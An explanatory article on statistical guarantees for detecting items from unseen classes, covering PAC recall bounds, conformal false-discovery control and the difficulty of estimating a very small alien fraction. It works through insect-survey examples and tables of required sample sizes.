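# Rare, clustered and gradually emerging classes: when guarantees for detecting unseen classes fail

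## What do guarantees for detecting unseen classes promise, and what do they assume?

Open category detection is the task of picking out items that belong to none of the classes in a classifier's training data. An ordinary classifier assigns every item to one of a fixed list of classes, so it puts an item from an unfamiliar class into a familiar one. Many methods try to detect these unfamiliar items, and a few come with a guarantee, which is a proof that limits how many unfamiliar items they miss or how many of their alarms are false. Each proof relies on assumptions about how the items arrive.

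*PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2022) introduces the problem with a survey of freshwater insects. Scientists train a classifier on certain species and run it on stream samples to detect environmental changes. The samples also contain species missing from the training data. The classifier counts these as known species, so the scientists draw wrong conclusions about the stream.

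The example is based on a real program, BugID. In *Automated processing and identification of benthic invertebrate samples*, Lytle, Martínez-Muñoz and colleagues (2010) trained it on photographs of nine kinds of stonefly larvae. When the test images showed only those nine, BugID identified 94.5% of them correctly. The researchers then added images of ten other common stream invertebrates, all absent from the training data. At a strict setting, BugID rejected 89.8% of these new images, but also 38.9% of the stonefly images. The researchers had derived their settings by treating each kind of stonefly in turn as unseen and the other eight as known. The 89.8% is therefore a measurement on ten particular unseen classes, and the rejection rate for an eleventh could be much higher or lower.

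A *nominal item* belongs to a class in the training data, and an *alien* belongs to a class missing from it. The *alien fraction*, α, is the share of incoming items that are aliens. Lytle and colleagues had about one alien image for every 3.5 stonefly images, so α was roughly 0.22. A detector gives each item an *anomaly score*, which is higher for items that look less like the training data, and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a *threshold*. *Recall* is the share of aliens that trigger an alarm, and the *false positive rate* is the share of nominal items that do. BugID's strict setting had a recall of 89.8% and a false positive rate of 38.9%. Lowering the threshold can increase recall and the false positive rate, but never reduces either.

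### A guarantee against misses

*Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the work, describes what the insect scientists would want. The system would raise an alarm for, say, 95% of the alien insects, and a scientist would examine each alarm, with as few wasted examinations as possible. A *recall guarantee* means that, with high probability, at least a stated share of aliens will trigger an alarm.

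Choosing the threshold would be easy with a stock of labelled aliens. One would score them all and put the threshold just under the top 95%. Usually no such stock exists, so Liu and colleagues work from two other samples. The *clean sample* contains no aliens. The *mixture sample* is an unlabelled set from deployment that holds a fraction α of them. Write F₀(x) for the share of nominal items that score x or less, Fₐ(x) for the same share among aliens, and Fₘ(x) for the same share in the mixture. Then

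Fₘ(x) = (1 − α)F₀(x) + αFₐ(x),

and rearranging gives the curve that nobody can observe directly:

Fₐ(x) = [Fₘ(x) − (1 − α)F₀(x)] / α.

The algorithm estimates Fₘ and F₀ from the two samples. The ideal threshold is the q-quantile of Fₐ, the score with a share q of the aliens at or below it, so recall is 1 − q. In practice, the algorithm tries every score in the two samples and keeps the highest one at which the estimate of Fₐ is at most q, because a higher threshold means fewer false alarms.

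For example, let α = 0.1, the target recall be 95% (so q = 0.05) and each sample contain 1,000 items. If 700 of the clean items score 0.50 or less, about 630 of the roughly 900 nominal items in the mixture should too. If 635 items in the mixture score 0.50 or less, the extra five are presumably aliens. Five is about 5% of the roughly 100 aliens in the mixture, which matches q, so the threshold is 0.50. The table repeats this calculation at four scores, using invented figures, and adds a column for a user who believes α is 0.2.

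| Score | Clean items at or below | Mixture items at or below | Estimate of Fₐ with α = 0.1 | Estimate of Fₐ with 0.2 in its place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 10% | 9.0% | 0% | 5% |
| 0.40 | 50% | 45.1% | 1% | 25.5% |
| 0.50 | 70% | 63.5% | 5% | 37.5% |
| 0.60 | 85% | 78.5% | 20% | 52.5% |

At the threshold of 0.50, the detector flags about 95 aliens and 270 nominal items in the mixture sample, or nearly three false alarms for every true one. The guarantee still holds because it covers only misses. It also holds for a poor detector, which can have a very high false positive rate. On six standard data sets, Liu and colleagues measured false positive rates from 0.06% to 85.05%.

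Few users know α exactly, but an upper bound α′ is enough if the detector is *admissible*, meaning that F₀(x) ≥ Fₘ(x) at every x. Loosely, the mixture must never look more normal than the clean sample. The last column of the table illustrates the effect of a loose bound. A user who enters 0.2 when α is 0.1 has to lower the threshold to 0.20, which raises the false positive rate from 30% to 90%.

The estimate of Fₐ is noisy because it comes from finite samples, and dividing by α magnifies the noise. The theorem allows for this error with two tolerances, ε and δ. Given large enough samples (the required size grows roughly as 1/α²), the threshold achieves a recall of at least 1 − q − ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Computer scientists call this kind of guarantee "probably approximately correct", which is the PAC in both titles. The probability is over the random draw of the two samples. The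 recall is the long-run fraction of aliens drawn from the alien distribution that score above the threshold. At a recall of 95%, a batch of ten independent aliens still has a 40% chance of including at least one miss.

### A guarantee against false alarms

Other methods bound false alarms, and they need neither a mixture sample nor a value for α. They start from a *calibration set*, a group of nominal items that the developers kept out of training, and they turn each new score into a rank. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give the formula for n calibration items:

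p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score) / (n + 1).

This fraction is the *conformal p-value*. With 99 calibration insects, a new insect that outscores all of them gets p = 0.01, and one that four of them match or beat gets p = 0.05. If the new insect is nominal and nothing sets it apart from the other 99, it is equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks, so its p-value has at most a 5% chance of being 0.05 or less. This guarantee does not depend on how good the detector is, because it comes from the calibration procedure, as *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) explains.

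A 5% cut-off on single items is a weak protection when the batch is large. A thousand nominal insects would set off about 50 alarms, perhaps alongside a handful of real ones. Users with large batches therefore usually set a target for the *false discovery rate* (FDR), the expected share of alarms that are false, where a batch without alarms counts as zero. The Benjamini–Hochberg rule, which dates from 1995, meets a target of 10% on a batch of m items in four steps:

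1. Compute a p-value for every item and sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the kth smallest p-value a limit of 10% × k/m.
3. Find the largest k at which the p-value is at or below its limit.
4. Raise an alarm on the k items with the smallest p-values, or on none if no k qualifies.

Suppose ten insects have p-values of 0.01, 0.01, 0.04, 0.04, 0.20 and five larger ones. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and so on up to 0.10. The third p-value is over its limit, but the fourth equals its limit, so the rule raises alarms for the first four insects, including the third.

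Every p-value in the batch uses the same calibration set, so the p-values are not independent. If the calibration insects have unusually low scores, all the new ones look more anomalous. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) proves that this dependence is always positive and that the Benjamini–Hochberg rule's guarantee still holds under it. *Adaptive novelty detection with false discovery rate guarantee* (Marandon, Lei and colleagues, 2022) extends the result to a wider class of detectors and gives the bound as the target multiplied by the nominal share of the batch. For a target of 10% and a batch with one alien in ten, the bound is 9%.

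The false discovery rate (FDR) is the share of alarms that are false, averaged over possible calibration sets and batches. Song, Jin and Candès (2026), in *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference*, point out that controlling this average gives no high-probability bound on the share of false alarms in the batch at hand. For example, the average is 10% if nine days have no false alarms and every alarm on the tenth day is false.

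FDR control also doesn't limit how many aliens a rule misses. A rule that never raises an alarm has zero recall, yet it satisfies every FDR target, as Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026) observe in *Beyond Validity*. Whether the Benjamini–Hochberg rule finds anything in a batch with few aliens depends on its statistical power, which validity does not guarantee.

### What each guarantee assumes

The table sets out the conditions behind the proofs.

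| | Recall guarantee | False-alarm guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal items | The clean sample consists of independent draws from one nominal distribution, and the nominal part of the mixture sample follows the same distribution | Calibration items and the nominal items in the batch are exchangeable, given the aliens |
| Aliens | Each item in the mixture sample is an alien with the same probability α, independently of the rest; all aliens, in the sample and afterwards, come from one fixed distribution | No condition on their number or variety; they may depend on one another |
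| Knowledge of α | Its value, or an upper bound plus an admissible detector | None |
| Technical conditions | F₀ and Fₐ are continuous; the clean and mixture samples are independent of each other | No two scores tie; the scoring rule treats calibration and batch items alike |

Items are *exchangeable* when their joint distribution does not depend on their order. Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable, but exchangeable items need not be independent. If a laboratory photographs all its insects, calibration and new, under one lamp of uncertain brightness, the brightness shifts all the scores together, but they remain exchangeable. If the lamp dims after the calibration photographs, the scores are no longer exchangeable. According to *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, data with a time order or a map position often fail the condition because the order or location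 of an observation carries information.

The words "given the aliens" in the table come from Marandon and colleagues. They mean that the nominal items must stay exchangeable whatever aliens appear with them. A flood that washes new species into the sample and also coats the familiar ones in silt would violate this, even though the familiar species are the same as before. The proof assumes very little about the aliens themselves. Hennhöfer and Preisach let them differ in distribution and depend on one another, provided they are independent of the nominal items.

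The recall guarantee, by contrast, depends heavily on assumptions about the aliens. Liu and colleagues note that a probability of detecting aliens only makes sense if the aliens come from a well-defined distribution. They consider this assumption appropriate for an insect survey but not for adversarial settings. They allow α to change after the threshold is set, because recall depends only on how much of the alien distribution lies above the threshold. For the same reason, a later change in the appearance of nominal items, here the familiar species, would affect the false positive rate but not recall.

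### Rare, clustered and gradual arrival

Arrival is *rare* when α is so small that a sample of practical size holds too few aliens to measure. At α = 0.001, a mixture sample of 1,000 items contains one alien on average and has a 37% chance of containing none. Even when a sample contains no aliens, the *missing mass*, the probability that the next item belongs to a class not yet seen in the sample, may be above zero. Rare aliens can satisfy every condition in the table, though a user may struggle to supply a useful upper bound on α.

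Arrival is *clustered* when aliens come in *bursts*, groups that arrive close together and resemble each other. These two properties can occur separately. If a single new species turns up at random moments through the year, its members look alike and their scores bunch together, but the draws are independent and the theorem applies. If a flood brings in twenty unrelated species on one day, the draws are not independent, because the chance that an item is an alien depends on whether its neighbours are.

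The synthetic aliens in the experiments of Liu and colleagues were clustered in neither way. Each one departed from the nominal pattern in three or four of nine measurements, chosen at random so that the aliens would not form "a tight cluster". The BugID images were clustered by specimen, since the 349 alien images came from only 100 specimens, three or four per specimen. Lytle and colleagues kept all images of a specimen together in either the training or the test data. Anyone who treated the 349 images as independent draws would overestimate how much they reveal about aliens in general.

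Arrival is *gradual* when a new class's share rises slowly from zero, a pattern called a *ramp*. The quantity of interest is then the *detection delay*, the number of items, or the time, between the class's first appearance and the alarm. This growth in number is compatible with the recall guarantee if it starts after the threshold is set and the new class matches the aliens in the mixture sample. If the ramp runs while the mixture sample is still being collected, early and late items have different chances of being aliens, so the sample no longer has a single α.

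Unlike a change in share, a change in appearance alters Fₐ itself. Suppose a new species enters a stream as hatchlings in spring, and the same number of larvae are full-grown by summer. Its share of the catch is the same, but a threshold set from the spring sample has no guarantee on the summer sample. Known classes can change too. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, calls the emergence of new classes concept evolution and change in known classes concept drift, and notes that a data stream can show both at once.

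## How much data does a guarantee against misses need when aliens are rare?

The recall guarantee holds for any α above zero, but the samples it needs grow very quickly as α shrinks. Liu and colleagues give the required size in Theorem 1 of their 2022 paper. Suppose the clean sample and the mixture sample contain n items each. If

n > ½ · ln[2 / (1 − √(1 − δ))] · (1/ε)² · [(2 − α)/α]²,

then recall is at least 1 − q − ε with probability at least 1 − δ. A user who wants a recall of 90% can enter q = 0.05 and leave ε = 0.05 for sampling error.

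### Why the size grows as 1/α²

The proof starts from an inequality that Pascal Massart proved in 1990. If one draws n independent scores and plots the share at or below each value, the probability that the plot differs from the true curve by more than e at any point is at most 2exp(−2ne²). Halving e without changing this bound requires four times as many scores.

The algorithm estimates both Fₘ and F₀ in this way, and dividing by α magnifies the errors. An error of e in the mixture curve shifts the estimate of Fₐ by e/α, and the same error in the clean curve shifts it by (1 − α)e/α. In the worst case these shifts add up to (2 − α)e/α, so each curve must be within αε/(2 − α) of the truth to keep the total below ε. Since n grows as the inverse square of the permitted error, it grows as 1/(ε²α²). The logarithm in the theorem comes from requiring each of the two independent samples to give an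 estimate this accurate with probability √(1 − δ).

In the invented insect survey with α = 0.1 and 1,000 items per sample, the threshold of 0.50 depended on a surplus of only five mixture items. If the scientists drew both samples again, the surplus would typically rise or fall by about 20 items, so the estimate of Fₐ at that score is 5%, give or take 20 percentage points.

The next table applies the theorem with ε = 0.05 and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05).

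| α | Items in each sample | Aliens in the mixture sample | Items to examine by hand to find 738 aliens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 315,000 | 31,500 | 7,400 |
| 0.01 | 35 million | 350,000 | 74,000 |
| 0.001 | 3.5 billion | 3.5 million | 738,000 |

The last column is included because 738 labelled aliens would be enough to plot Fₐ directly, with the same accuracy and confidence. At α = 0.001, aliens are so rare that finding that many takes about 738,000 items. The theorem requires nearly 5,000 times more because it applies when we don't know which items are the aliens. Even the BugID test, where α was about 0.22, would have needed some 57,000 images in each sample, whereas Lytle and colleagues had roughly 1,600 in total.

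Relying more heavily on one of the samples doesn't help much. In a second theorem, Liu and colleagues derive the best split of a fixed total between clean and mixture items, which approaches half and half as α approaches zero. Even with an unlimited clean sample, the mixture sample would need about 738/α² items, or 738 million at α = 0.001.

### What happened in the experiments

Liu and colleagues first tested the algorithm on their synthetic data. They scored the items with Isolation Forest, a detector that splits the data at random and gives high scores to items that end up alone after few splits. They set a target recall of 95% and ran every combination of five values of α and five sample sizes 100 times. In each run, they measured the threshold's performance on 20,000 fresh aliens and 20,000 fresh nominal items.

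The middle columns below give the average recall. Because an average can hide bad runs, the researchers also found the recall that 95 of the 100 runs reached, and calculated the sample size the theorem would require to guarantee it. The last two columns give this recall and sample size for n = 10,000, with the recall worked back from the reported sample sizes.

| α | Average recall, n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | Recall reached by 95 of 100 runs | n required by the theorem for that recall |
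|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 71.0% | 88.4% | 91.8% | 85% | 9.3 million |
| 0.05 | 82.6% | 92.3% | 94.5% | 90% | 1.6 million |
| 0.10 | 90.6% | 93.4% | 95.1% | 92% | 860,000 |
| 0.20 | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.9% | 93% | 780,000 |
| 0.50 | 95.2% | 95.1% | 95.0% | 94% | 380,000 |

The worst result, in the top left corner, comes from a mixture sample with only one alien. One item there moves the estimate of Fₐ by 100 percentage points, so changing the target has little effect. Recall was 71.0% at targets of 90%, 95% and 98%.

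Small samples also made the false positive rate erratic. At α = 0.01 and n = 10,000, a threshold set with full knowledge of the aliens would have flagged 1.4% of nominal items. The median run flagged 0.6% because its threshold was too high, while a few runs with very low thresholds pulled the average up to 5.4%. The researchers tried smoothing the estimate of Fₐ so that it never decreased, since the true Fₐ never does. This raised average recall to 98.1% but the average false positive rate to 49.5%, and they kept the simpler version.

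The theorem is clearly pessimistic here. For α = 0.01, it required about 35 million items, roughly 930 times as many as the researchers used. If the trend in their results continues, 90% recall in 95 of 100 runs might take 40,000 to 100,000 items, though this is a rough guess.

Much of this gap comes from the detector's quality. The theorem covers every detector, including very bad ones, whereas Isolation Forest separated these synthetic aliens well. When few nominal items score above the threshold, there is little nominal noise to magnify. With complete separation, the required size would grow only as 1/α. But with a weak detector whose threshold falls in the middle of the nominal scores, it takes about 800 million items at α = 0.001 to bring two standard errors down to five percentage points. The theorem overstates the required size for that detector by a factor of about four.

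On real data, the detectors ranged from excellent to nearly useless. Liu and colleagues took eight standard data sets and treated some classes as nominal and the rest as alien. They used Isolation Forest on all but Tiny ImageNet, for which they trained a neural network. The results below are for α = 0.1 and a target recall of 95%. The last column comes from a later experiment, in which they used a value of α that was 8% too high.

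| Data set | Items per sample | Recall | False positive rate | False positive rate with 0.108 entered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter Recognition | 802 | 89.8% | 23.6% | 30.5% |
| Page Blocks (document layout) | 1,112 | 90.5% | 18.8% | 25.4% |
| Optical Digits | 1,492 | 90.8% | 23.1% | 29.6% |
| Landsat (satellite images) | 1,600 | 90.2% | 34.8% | 42.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet (photographs) | 5,263 | 91.2% | 63.8% | 67.8% |
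| Shuttle (spacecraft readings) | 8,777 | 95.2% | 0.2% | 17.4% |
| Covertype (forest types) | 10,000 | 91.9% | 79.0% | 81.6% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10,000 | 93.6% | 34.0% | 42.7% |

Recall fell short of the target on every data set except Shuttle, even though one item in ten was an alien. The researchers tabulate no benchmark results with α below 0.1, so all the evidence on rare aliens comes from the synthetic data.

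Isolation Forest dates from 2008, and newer detectors do better on some problems. *CUBE* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve methods on insect photographs from Barro Colorado Island in Panama. With thresholds that classified 95% of one group correctly, known or unknown, the methods misclassified between 16.1% and 81.5% of the other group. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) provides a harder test, with 655 photographs of things that fit none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. At a false positive rate of 5%, every combination of classifier and detector missed at least 51% of them. A 95% recall guarantee could still hold on such images, but the threshold would have to flag more than 5% of nominal items, and probably far more.

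The user can at least find an upper limit on the false positive rate in advance, using a corollary of the theorem and the clean sample. With α = 0.1 and the same tolerances as before, adding this limit raises the required size of each sample from about 315,000 to 366,000, and the limit is then within 0.3 percentage points of the rate measured on the clean sample. The false positive rate is no harder to measure when aliens are rare, since it depends only on nominal items.

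### The cost of overstating α

Entering an upper bound α′ in place of α seems to be an easy way to avoid such large samples. By another corollary, a user with an admissible detector who does this needs only samples sized for α′, and the recall guarantee is just as strong. If α is 0.001 and the user enters 0.1, each sample needs 315,000 items instead of 3.5 billion.

The user pays for this in false alarms. With α′ in the formula, the algorithm no longer estimates Fₐ. It estimates the blend

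F′ₐ(x) = (1 − α/α′)F₀(x) + (α/α′)Fₐ(x).

In effect, the surplus α′ − α consists of imaginary aliens that look exactly like nominal items. A threshold low enough to flag 95% of all the supposed aliens must also flag most of the imaginary ones, and therefore a similar share of the real nominal items.

A perfect detector makes the damage easy to calculate. Suppose every alien outscores every nominal item. Below the lowest alien score, Fₐ is zero, so the blend is just (1 − α/α′)F₀(x). The algorithm puts the threshold where this equals q, which gives

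false positive rate = 1 − q / (1 − α/α′).

If 1 − α/α′ is no greater than q, the threshold stays above all the nominal scores and there are no false alarms. For q = 0.05, the results are:

| Value entered | False positive rate of a perfect detector |
|---|---|
| 5% too high | 0% |
| 10% too high | 45% |
| 20% too high | 70% |
| Twice the true α | 90% |
| 100 times the true α | 95% |

In the last row, α = 0.001 and α′ = 0.1. Among a million items, the detector would catch all 1,000 aliens but also flag almost 950,000 nominal items. Flagging 95% of items at random would give the same false positive rate and a recall of 95%, without samples or a detector. A tighter bound of 0.002 would still require about 870 million items in each sample, and the false positive rate would be 90%.

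Stray aliens in the clean sample have a similar effect. If α is 0.001 and one "clean" item in 2,000 is an alien, the algorithm removes half of the alien surplus when it subtracts the clean curve. A user who enters the correct α then gets the same result as one who entered twice the correct value, and a perfect detector flags 90% of nominal items. So the clean sample has to be very large and almost free of errors.

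Liu and colleagues tested the effect of overstating the proportion of aliens by adding between 0.002 and 0.010 to true values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. On the six data sets other than the two image collections, recall rose by at most 4.7 percentage points and the false positive rate by up to 24.6 points. In the 2018 version of the experiment, they found increases of up to 33.6 points.

Shuttle is the closest of their data sets to the perfect case. With α = 0.1, entering 0.104 raised the false positive rate on Shuttle from 0.2% to 3.6%, and entering 0.108 raised it to 17.4%. The formula gives 0% and 32.5% for these values. Sampling noise probably explains both differences. It shifts the threshold from run to run, which smooths out the formula's sudden jump, and the algorithm keeps the highest acceptable score, which pushes thresholds up. On Covertype, the detector was already flagging 79.0% of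 nominal items, so the false positive rate had less room to rise.

The largest overstatement in these tests was 10%. But for a class that makes up about one item in a thousand, an expert's upper bound could easily be ten times too high. The guarantee is then of little use unless a method can estimate such a small α much more accurately.

### Reusing a threshold, enriching the sample and accepting more misses

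Liu and colleagues acknowledge that small values of α are a problem. They argue, among other replies, that a threshold stays valid when only α changes, so scientists could collect the mixture sample where unfamiliar insects are common and use the threshold where they are rare.

This move preserves recall but increases the number of false alarms per alien detected. In the invented survey, the threshold gave nearly three false alarms for every true one at α = 0.1, and it gives about 315 at α = 0.001.

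A more serious difficulty is that α often changes because particular classes arrive or leave, which also changes the alien distribution. Suppose 90% of the aliens in the mixture sample belong to a species that the detector always catches, and 10% to a species that it catches half the time, so recall is 95%. If the first species dies out, α falls by nine tenths and recall falls to 50%.

*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) shows the same pattern in a robotics experiment with a warning system designed to miss 5% of failures. The researchers varied how often test runs began in the upper half of a room. The miss rate stayed near 5% if a quarter or half of the runs in the collected data had begun there. If none had, the miss rate rose as more test runs began in the upper half.

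Liu and colleagues also suggest increasing the share of aliens in the mixture sample. Raising this share, α, from 0.001 to 0.1 cuts the required sample size by a factor of about 11,000. But the extra aliens must have the same distribution of scores as those the system will encounter, and the user must know the new α.

The obvious ways of finding extra aliens can each violate the first condition. A laboratory might keep only the 10% of items with the highest anomaly scores and treat the clean sample the same way. If 20% of aliens score below the cutoff, the calculation omits them, and a threshold that catches 95% of the remaining aliens catches only 76% of all aliens. Collecting aliens elsewhere also introduces bias. Tan and colleagues measured how often a random unknown insect scored higher than a random known one. For their main method, this was 95.8% for unknown local species, 98.7% for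 species from other regions and 99.1% for insects that were not moths. A sample enriched with the easier insects would produce a threshold too high for the local species.

Adding specimens that an expert has already identified as aliens would determine α. But anyone with 738 such specimens that are representative of future aliens can plot Fₐ directly, without the mixture sample.

Lower recall may be acceptable when aliens are rare. Missing half the aliens at α = 0.001 means one miss in 2,000 items, whereas missing 5% of them at α = 0.1 means one in 200. However, the theorem still requires a lot of data. Raising ε from 0.05 to 0.5 reduces the required number of items by a factor of 100. At α = 0.001, that still leaves 35 million items for a guaranteed recall of only 45%.

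One could go further and limit misses as a share of all items, say to one in 200. At α = 0.001, a system that never raised an alarm would meet that limit, because it would miss only one item in 1,000. Liu and colleagues exclude applications in which a single undetected alien is a serious threat. They write that the only options in those cases are to collect more data or accept more false alarms.

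### Labelling items as they arrive

Most of the extra data is needed because we don't know which items are aliens, so the most direct remedy is to pay experts to label items. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) describes a system that does this continuously. At first it sends every item to an expert. As labelled aliens accumulate, it calculates an upper limit on the share of aliens that each possible threshold would miss, and it raises the threshold once that limit is below a target such as 5%. From then on, experts examine every flagged item. They also examine a small random share of the others, because the estimate would otherwise never include aliens that the threshold misses.

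The method needs no value for α and no clean sample, and its guarantee covers misses, like that of Liu and colleagues. It also assumes that the aliens' distribution stays the same. In case it changes, Vishwakarma and colleagues propose discarding old labels after a while. This shortens but does not eliminate the period in which the system misses too many aliens.

When aliens are rare, it takes a long time before the experts' workload can fall. The upper limit has to be valid at every moment, which takes more labels than a single estimate. With a 5% target and 95% confidence, the researchers' formula implies that the threshold can't move until at least about 10,000 aliens have been labelled. At α = 0.2, the value in their synthetic tests, experts would find that many within about 50,000 items. At α = 0.001, they would have to examine about 10 million.

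## Can a very small alien fraction be estimated or bounded?

The recall guarantee needs α or an upper bound on it, and a bound of twice the true value makes even a perfect detector flag 90% of nominal items. How accurately a user can estimate α depends on the data available. With only unlabelled scores, the user has to infer the number of aliens from the difference between the clean and mixture samples. With an expert's help, the user can inspect random items and count the aliens among them. If the training set is a random sample of the data the classifier will be used on, its class counts give an estimate of the missing mass, which in that case equals α.

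### Unlabelled scores give a lower bound

In the invented insect survey, 70% of clean items and 63.5% of mixture items scored 0.50 or less. Even if no alien scored that low, nominal items could make up at most 63.5/70 of the mixture, or 90.7%. So α is at least 9.3%. The same reasoning works at every score x:

α ≥ 1 − Fₘ(x)/F₀(x).

Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, prove this inequality for classifiers in general and add a margin for sampling error. The bound is tightest where there are nominal items but no aliens. At a score of 0.20, it equals the true value of 10%.

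There is no matching upper bound on α, because aliens that resemble nominal items can't be told apart from them by score. Suppose α is 0.2, and half the aliens belong to a species that the detector can't distinguish from nominal items. The clean and mixture curves are then the same as before. A user who concludes that α is 0.1 gets the threshold of 0.50, which catches 95% of the distinguishable aliens but only 30% of the lookalikes, so recall is 62.5%. By the same algebra, every value of α from 0.1 to 1 fits the two curves. α is therefore not identifiable, meaning that even an infinite amount of data would not determine its value.

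Blanchard and colleagues get around this by defining α as the smallest share of aliens that can explain the difference between the two distributions. Equivalently, they assume that the alien distribution is not a mixture that includes some of the nominal distribution. This definition gives α a single value, and they construct an estimator that converges to it as both samples grow.

### Why no upper bound holds for every distribution

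Blanchard and colleagues prove that, even with that convention, the only distribution-free upper bound on α (one valid for all nominal and alien distributions) is the trivial one, α ≤ 1.

Suppose a procedure takes two samples and reports that α is at most 0.2. One can choose a region of the data so small that only one nominal item in a million falls there. A second stream could then consist entirely of aliens that look just like the items in the first stream, except that those replacing the nominal items never fall in that region. This gap is enough to satisfy the convention, so α in the second stream is 1. But a mixture sample of 1,000 items from the first stream has a 99.9% chance of containing no nominal item from the region, so the two streams produce practically the same samples. The procedure therefore reports a bound of 0.2 for both, even though α is 1 in the second. A larger sample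 doesn't fix this, because one can always choose a smaller region.

As a corollary, for any sample size and any estimator, some pair of distributions makes the estimator's average error at least 1/6, or about 17 percentage points. An estimator can still converge for each fixed pair, but nobody can say in advance how large a sample is enough.

The proof requires nominal distributions with regions of arbitrarily small probability. Every continuous distribution has such regions, and the recall guarantee assumes continuous scores. If the data can take only finitely many values, a useful upper bound is possible.

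Otherwise the user has to assume something about the aliens. The simplest assumption is that no alien scores within a certain range. If the scientists knew that no alien scored below 0.20, the inequality would become an equality there, and α could be bounded on both sides. With 1,000 items per sample, the estimate at 0.20 is 10% with a standard error of about 12 percentage points, so the 95% upper bound would still be loose, at about 30%. For α = 0.001, keeping the upper bound to about twice the true value would take about 49 million items in each sample. With a better detector that scored 70% of nominal items below the lowest alien, the number would fall to about 2.3 million.

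Other assumptions concern the measurements. *Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence* (2026) uses pairs of features that are unrelated within each of the two groups. Suppose, for example, that size and colour are unrelated among nominal insects and among aliens, but aliens are on average larger and darker. Mixing the groups then creates a correlation between size and colour. The covariance in the mixture, divided by the product of the shifts that aliens cause in average size and average colour, equals (1 − α)/α, which gives α. But these shifts are proportional to α, so they are hard to measure when α is small. If aliens differ from nominal insects by three standard deviations and α is 0.001, the average moves by 0.003 standard deviations, and measuring that to within 10% takes about 22 million items per sample. The assumption is also doubtful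 when the nominal items come from several species, since size and colour may vary together across species.

*Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data*, by a different team (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), assumes a particular mathematical form for the ratio between the class densities. This assumption makes α identifiable even when new and known classes overlap, and it yields confidence intervals for α. The intervals are valid asymptotically, provided the assumed form is correct.

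### Nine estimators compared

An estimate without a guarantee may be good enough in practice. Liu and colleagues compared nine estimators on synthetic data, with samples of up to 1,000 items and alien fractions (α) of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. The synthetic aliens were fairly well separated from the nominal items, so the smallest α consistent with the data was close to the true one.

Four of the nine were versions of a kernel method, which represents each sample as a point in an abstract space and looks for the smallest α that leaves a plausible alien distribution. Two of these versions used the raw measurements and two used anomaly scores. Another two methods, ROC and C-ROC, train a classifier to separate the clean sample from the mixture and then apply the inequality above to its output. The SPY method adds some clean items to the mixture, uses their scores to pick out mixture items that are probably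 aliens, and trains a second classifier on those. The remaining two methods test whether a candidate value of α leaves a legitimate alien curve. One of them, the researchers' own, uses repeated resampling to judge how much of the curve's irregularity is due to chance.

When α and the samples were both small, the kernel methods on raw measurements greatly overestimated α. Using anomaly scores helped a little. ROC and C-ROC tended to underestimate α, which is the dangerous error because it raises the threshold and reduces recall. The researchers' own method tended to overestimate α. The estimates from every method except SPY moved towards the true value as the samples grew.

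They then ran five of the methods on the six benchmark data sets other than the image collections, leaving out the kernel methods because they require so much computation. SPY again overestimated α throughout and caused many false alarms. The other four performed similarly, except that the researchers' own method seriously underestimated α on Covertype when it used Isolation Forest scores. They advise computing three estimates, then using their own if the three agree and C-ROC otherwise.

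This is encouraging for an α of 0.1 or more. But the smallest value tested is 100 times larger than one alien in a thousand, and the overestimates were worst for the smallest values. The resampling method, as published, tries candidate values in steps of 0.005, so it can't return anything below 0.005. Liu and colleagues write that they know of no method that gives a non-trivial upper bound on α in their setting. They suggest relying on domain knowledge, earlier data or an inspected sample.

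### Inspecting items by hand

Inspection avoids the problem of lookalikes, provided that the expert can recognise them. The impossibility theorem doesn't apply, because it concerns unlabelled samples.

Suppose an expert examines n random items and finds no aliens. If the alien fraction is α, the probability of this is (1 − α)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of α at which this probability falls to 5%:

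(1 − α)ⁿ = 0.05, so α = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

This is the *rule of three*. For n = 3,000 the bound is 0.1%, because any larger α would have produced at least one alien more than 95% of the time. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, trace the rule's use in medicine to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who warned doctors that seeing no complications does not mean there is no risk.

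If α really is 0.001, though, the expert will probably find some aliens among 3,000 items. The corresponding bounds come from the Poisson distribution.

| Aliens found in 3,000 items | Share found | 95% upper bound on α |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.16% |
| 3 | 0.10% | 0.26% |
| 6 | 0.20% | 0.39% |

If inspection finds three aliens, the expected number, the bound is 2.6 times the true value. Reducing it to twice the true value takes about six aliens, or 6,000 items at α = 0.001. Getting within 10% takes about 300 aliens and 300,000 items. That is about 40% of the inspection needed to find 738 aliens, and finding that many would make α unnecessary. Inspecting relatively few items can show that aliens are rare, but a bound tight enough for the threshold calculation requires many more.

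The calculation assumes that each inspected item is an independent random draw from the stream the detector will face. Inspecting 3,000 insects from one site, or from one calm week, reveals little about other sites and weeks. Suppose the insects come from 30 nets of 100, and in each net either all of them are aliens or none are. The expert has then made only 30 independent observations, so the zero-alien bound is about 10% instead of 0.1%. Even with independent draws, an expert who overlooks one alien in five should divide the bound by 0.8, which raises it from 0.1% to 0.125%.

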